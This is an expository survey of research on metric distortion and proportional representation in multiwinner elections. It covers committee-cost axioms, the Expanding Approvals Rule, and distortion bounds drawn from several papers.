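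*The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris, 2022) defines a voter's cost as her distance to the q-th closest member of a k-member committee. The best possible distortion is infinite if q is at most k/3, grows in proportion to the number of voters if q is between k/3 and k/2, and is 3 if q is above k/2. In the last range, any two voters' q closest members overlap, so the triangle inequality holds for whole committees. One can then treat each committee as a single candidate and apply a single-winner rule.

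### What proportionality costs in a space

Jerrett and Anshelevich (2025), in *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space*, assume that the rule knows all distances, so any loss comes from its aim rather than from missing information. The committee is chosen from the voters, and each voter cares about her total distance to all its members. Their main axiom requires any group of at least ℓn/k voters to have at least ℓ committee members nearby. A member is nearby if her distance to someone in the group is at most the largest distance between any two voters in the group. They prove that some committee always satisfies this axiom with at most twice the lowest possible total distance, and that no smaller factor works in every case.

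The triangle inequality suggests why the factor is 2. The benchmark for every committee is one with all its members at the best single location. The distance between a voter and a member is at most the sum of their distances to that location. If the members are distributed like the electorate, those two distances have the same average, so the total distance between voters and members is at most twice the benchmark's. The ratio can be close to 2. For example, an electorate might have 100 equally large groups, one in the centre and the others at distance 1 from it and 2 from each other. With 100 seats, giving each group a seat makes the total distance 1.98 times what it would be if every seat went to the centre.

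Proportional rules for approval committees have no such constant, but part of the difference comes from measuring costs instead of benefits. In the election where a proportional committee of 100 gets 190 approvals and AV's committee gets 1,000, the proportional committee has 81% fewer approvals. If each voter instead has a cost of 1 for every member they don't approve of, the total costs are 9,810 and 9,000, so the proportional committee's total is only 9% higher.

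The result that EJR preserves about 3/4 of the best coverage does not carry over to minimizing voters' total distance to their nearest member. Suppose 91 of 100 voters live at one point, the other nine live at nine different points close together, and there are ten seats. One member at each of these ten points would make the total distance zero. Jerrett and Anshelevich's axiom gives the large group nine seats, which leaves one for the other nine voters. The total distance is then positive, so no constant-factor guarantee is possible.

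The opposite fault occurs when a small group has too many committee members close to it. A second axiom addresses this by requiring more than (ℓ − 1)n/k voters near any ℓ members. Some committee always satisfies both axioms with a total distance at most four times the lowest possible.

### Proportionality from rankings alone

*Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection* (Kalayci, Kempe and Kher, 2023) combines proportionality and distortion in one definition. For every group of voters entitled to t seats, it compares their total distance to their nearest t committee members with their total distance to the t candidates who would suit the group best. With one seat, the only such group is the whole electorate, and the ratio of these distances is ordinary metric distortion. With more seats, no constant bound on the ratio is possible in general, but one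 exists if groups must be somewhat larger than usual to be entitled to seats. If they must be twice the usual size, the ratio can be kept to at most about 14.4.

The Expanding Approvals Rule achieves this using only rankings. It counts each voter's first choice as approved, then her first two, and so on. As soon as n/k of the remaining voters approve a candidate, the rule elects that candidate and sets those voters aside.

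Kalayci and Kempe (2026), in *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, measure how much proportionality is lost when only rankings are known, not distances. They start from an axiom for rankings by Brill and Peters. If a group of at least ℓn/k voters all have the same ℓ candidates among their top j, then at least ℓ committee members must each be in the top j of someone in the group. Kalayci and Kempe show that this axiom implies that if a group of that size all have the same ℓ candidates within distance r, then at least ℓ committee members are each within 3r of someone in the group.

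To see where the 3 comes from, let j be the lowest position that any voter in the group gives any of the ℓ candidates, and let v be a voter who ranks one of them there. All of v's top j candidates are within r of her. Any other voter in the group is within r of the same candidate as v, so she is at most 2r from v and has at least j candidates within 3r. Her top j are therefore within 3r, and by the axiom, at least ℓ members are among the group's top choices.

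With known distances, a version of the Expanding Approvals Rule achieves the same guarantee with r in place of 3r, so missing information weakens the guarantee by at most a factor of 3 here. When the aim is to minimise voters' total distance to their nearest committee member, however, missing information can make the distortion infinite. *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a committee with the best single candidate instead of the best committee. It considers committees for which, given any outside candidate, at most a certain fraction of voters prefer that candidate to every member. If that fraction is below one half by a fixed margin, the distortion is below 3, and some committee of five achieves at most 2.7384.
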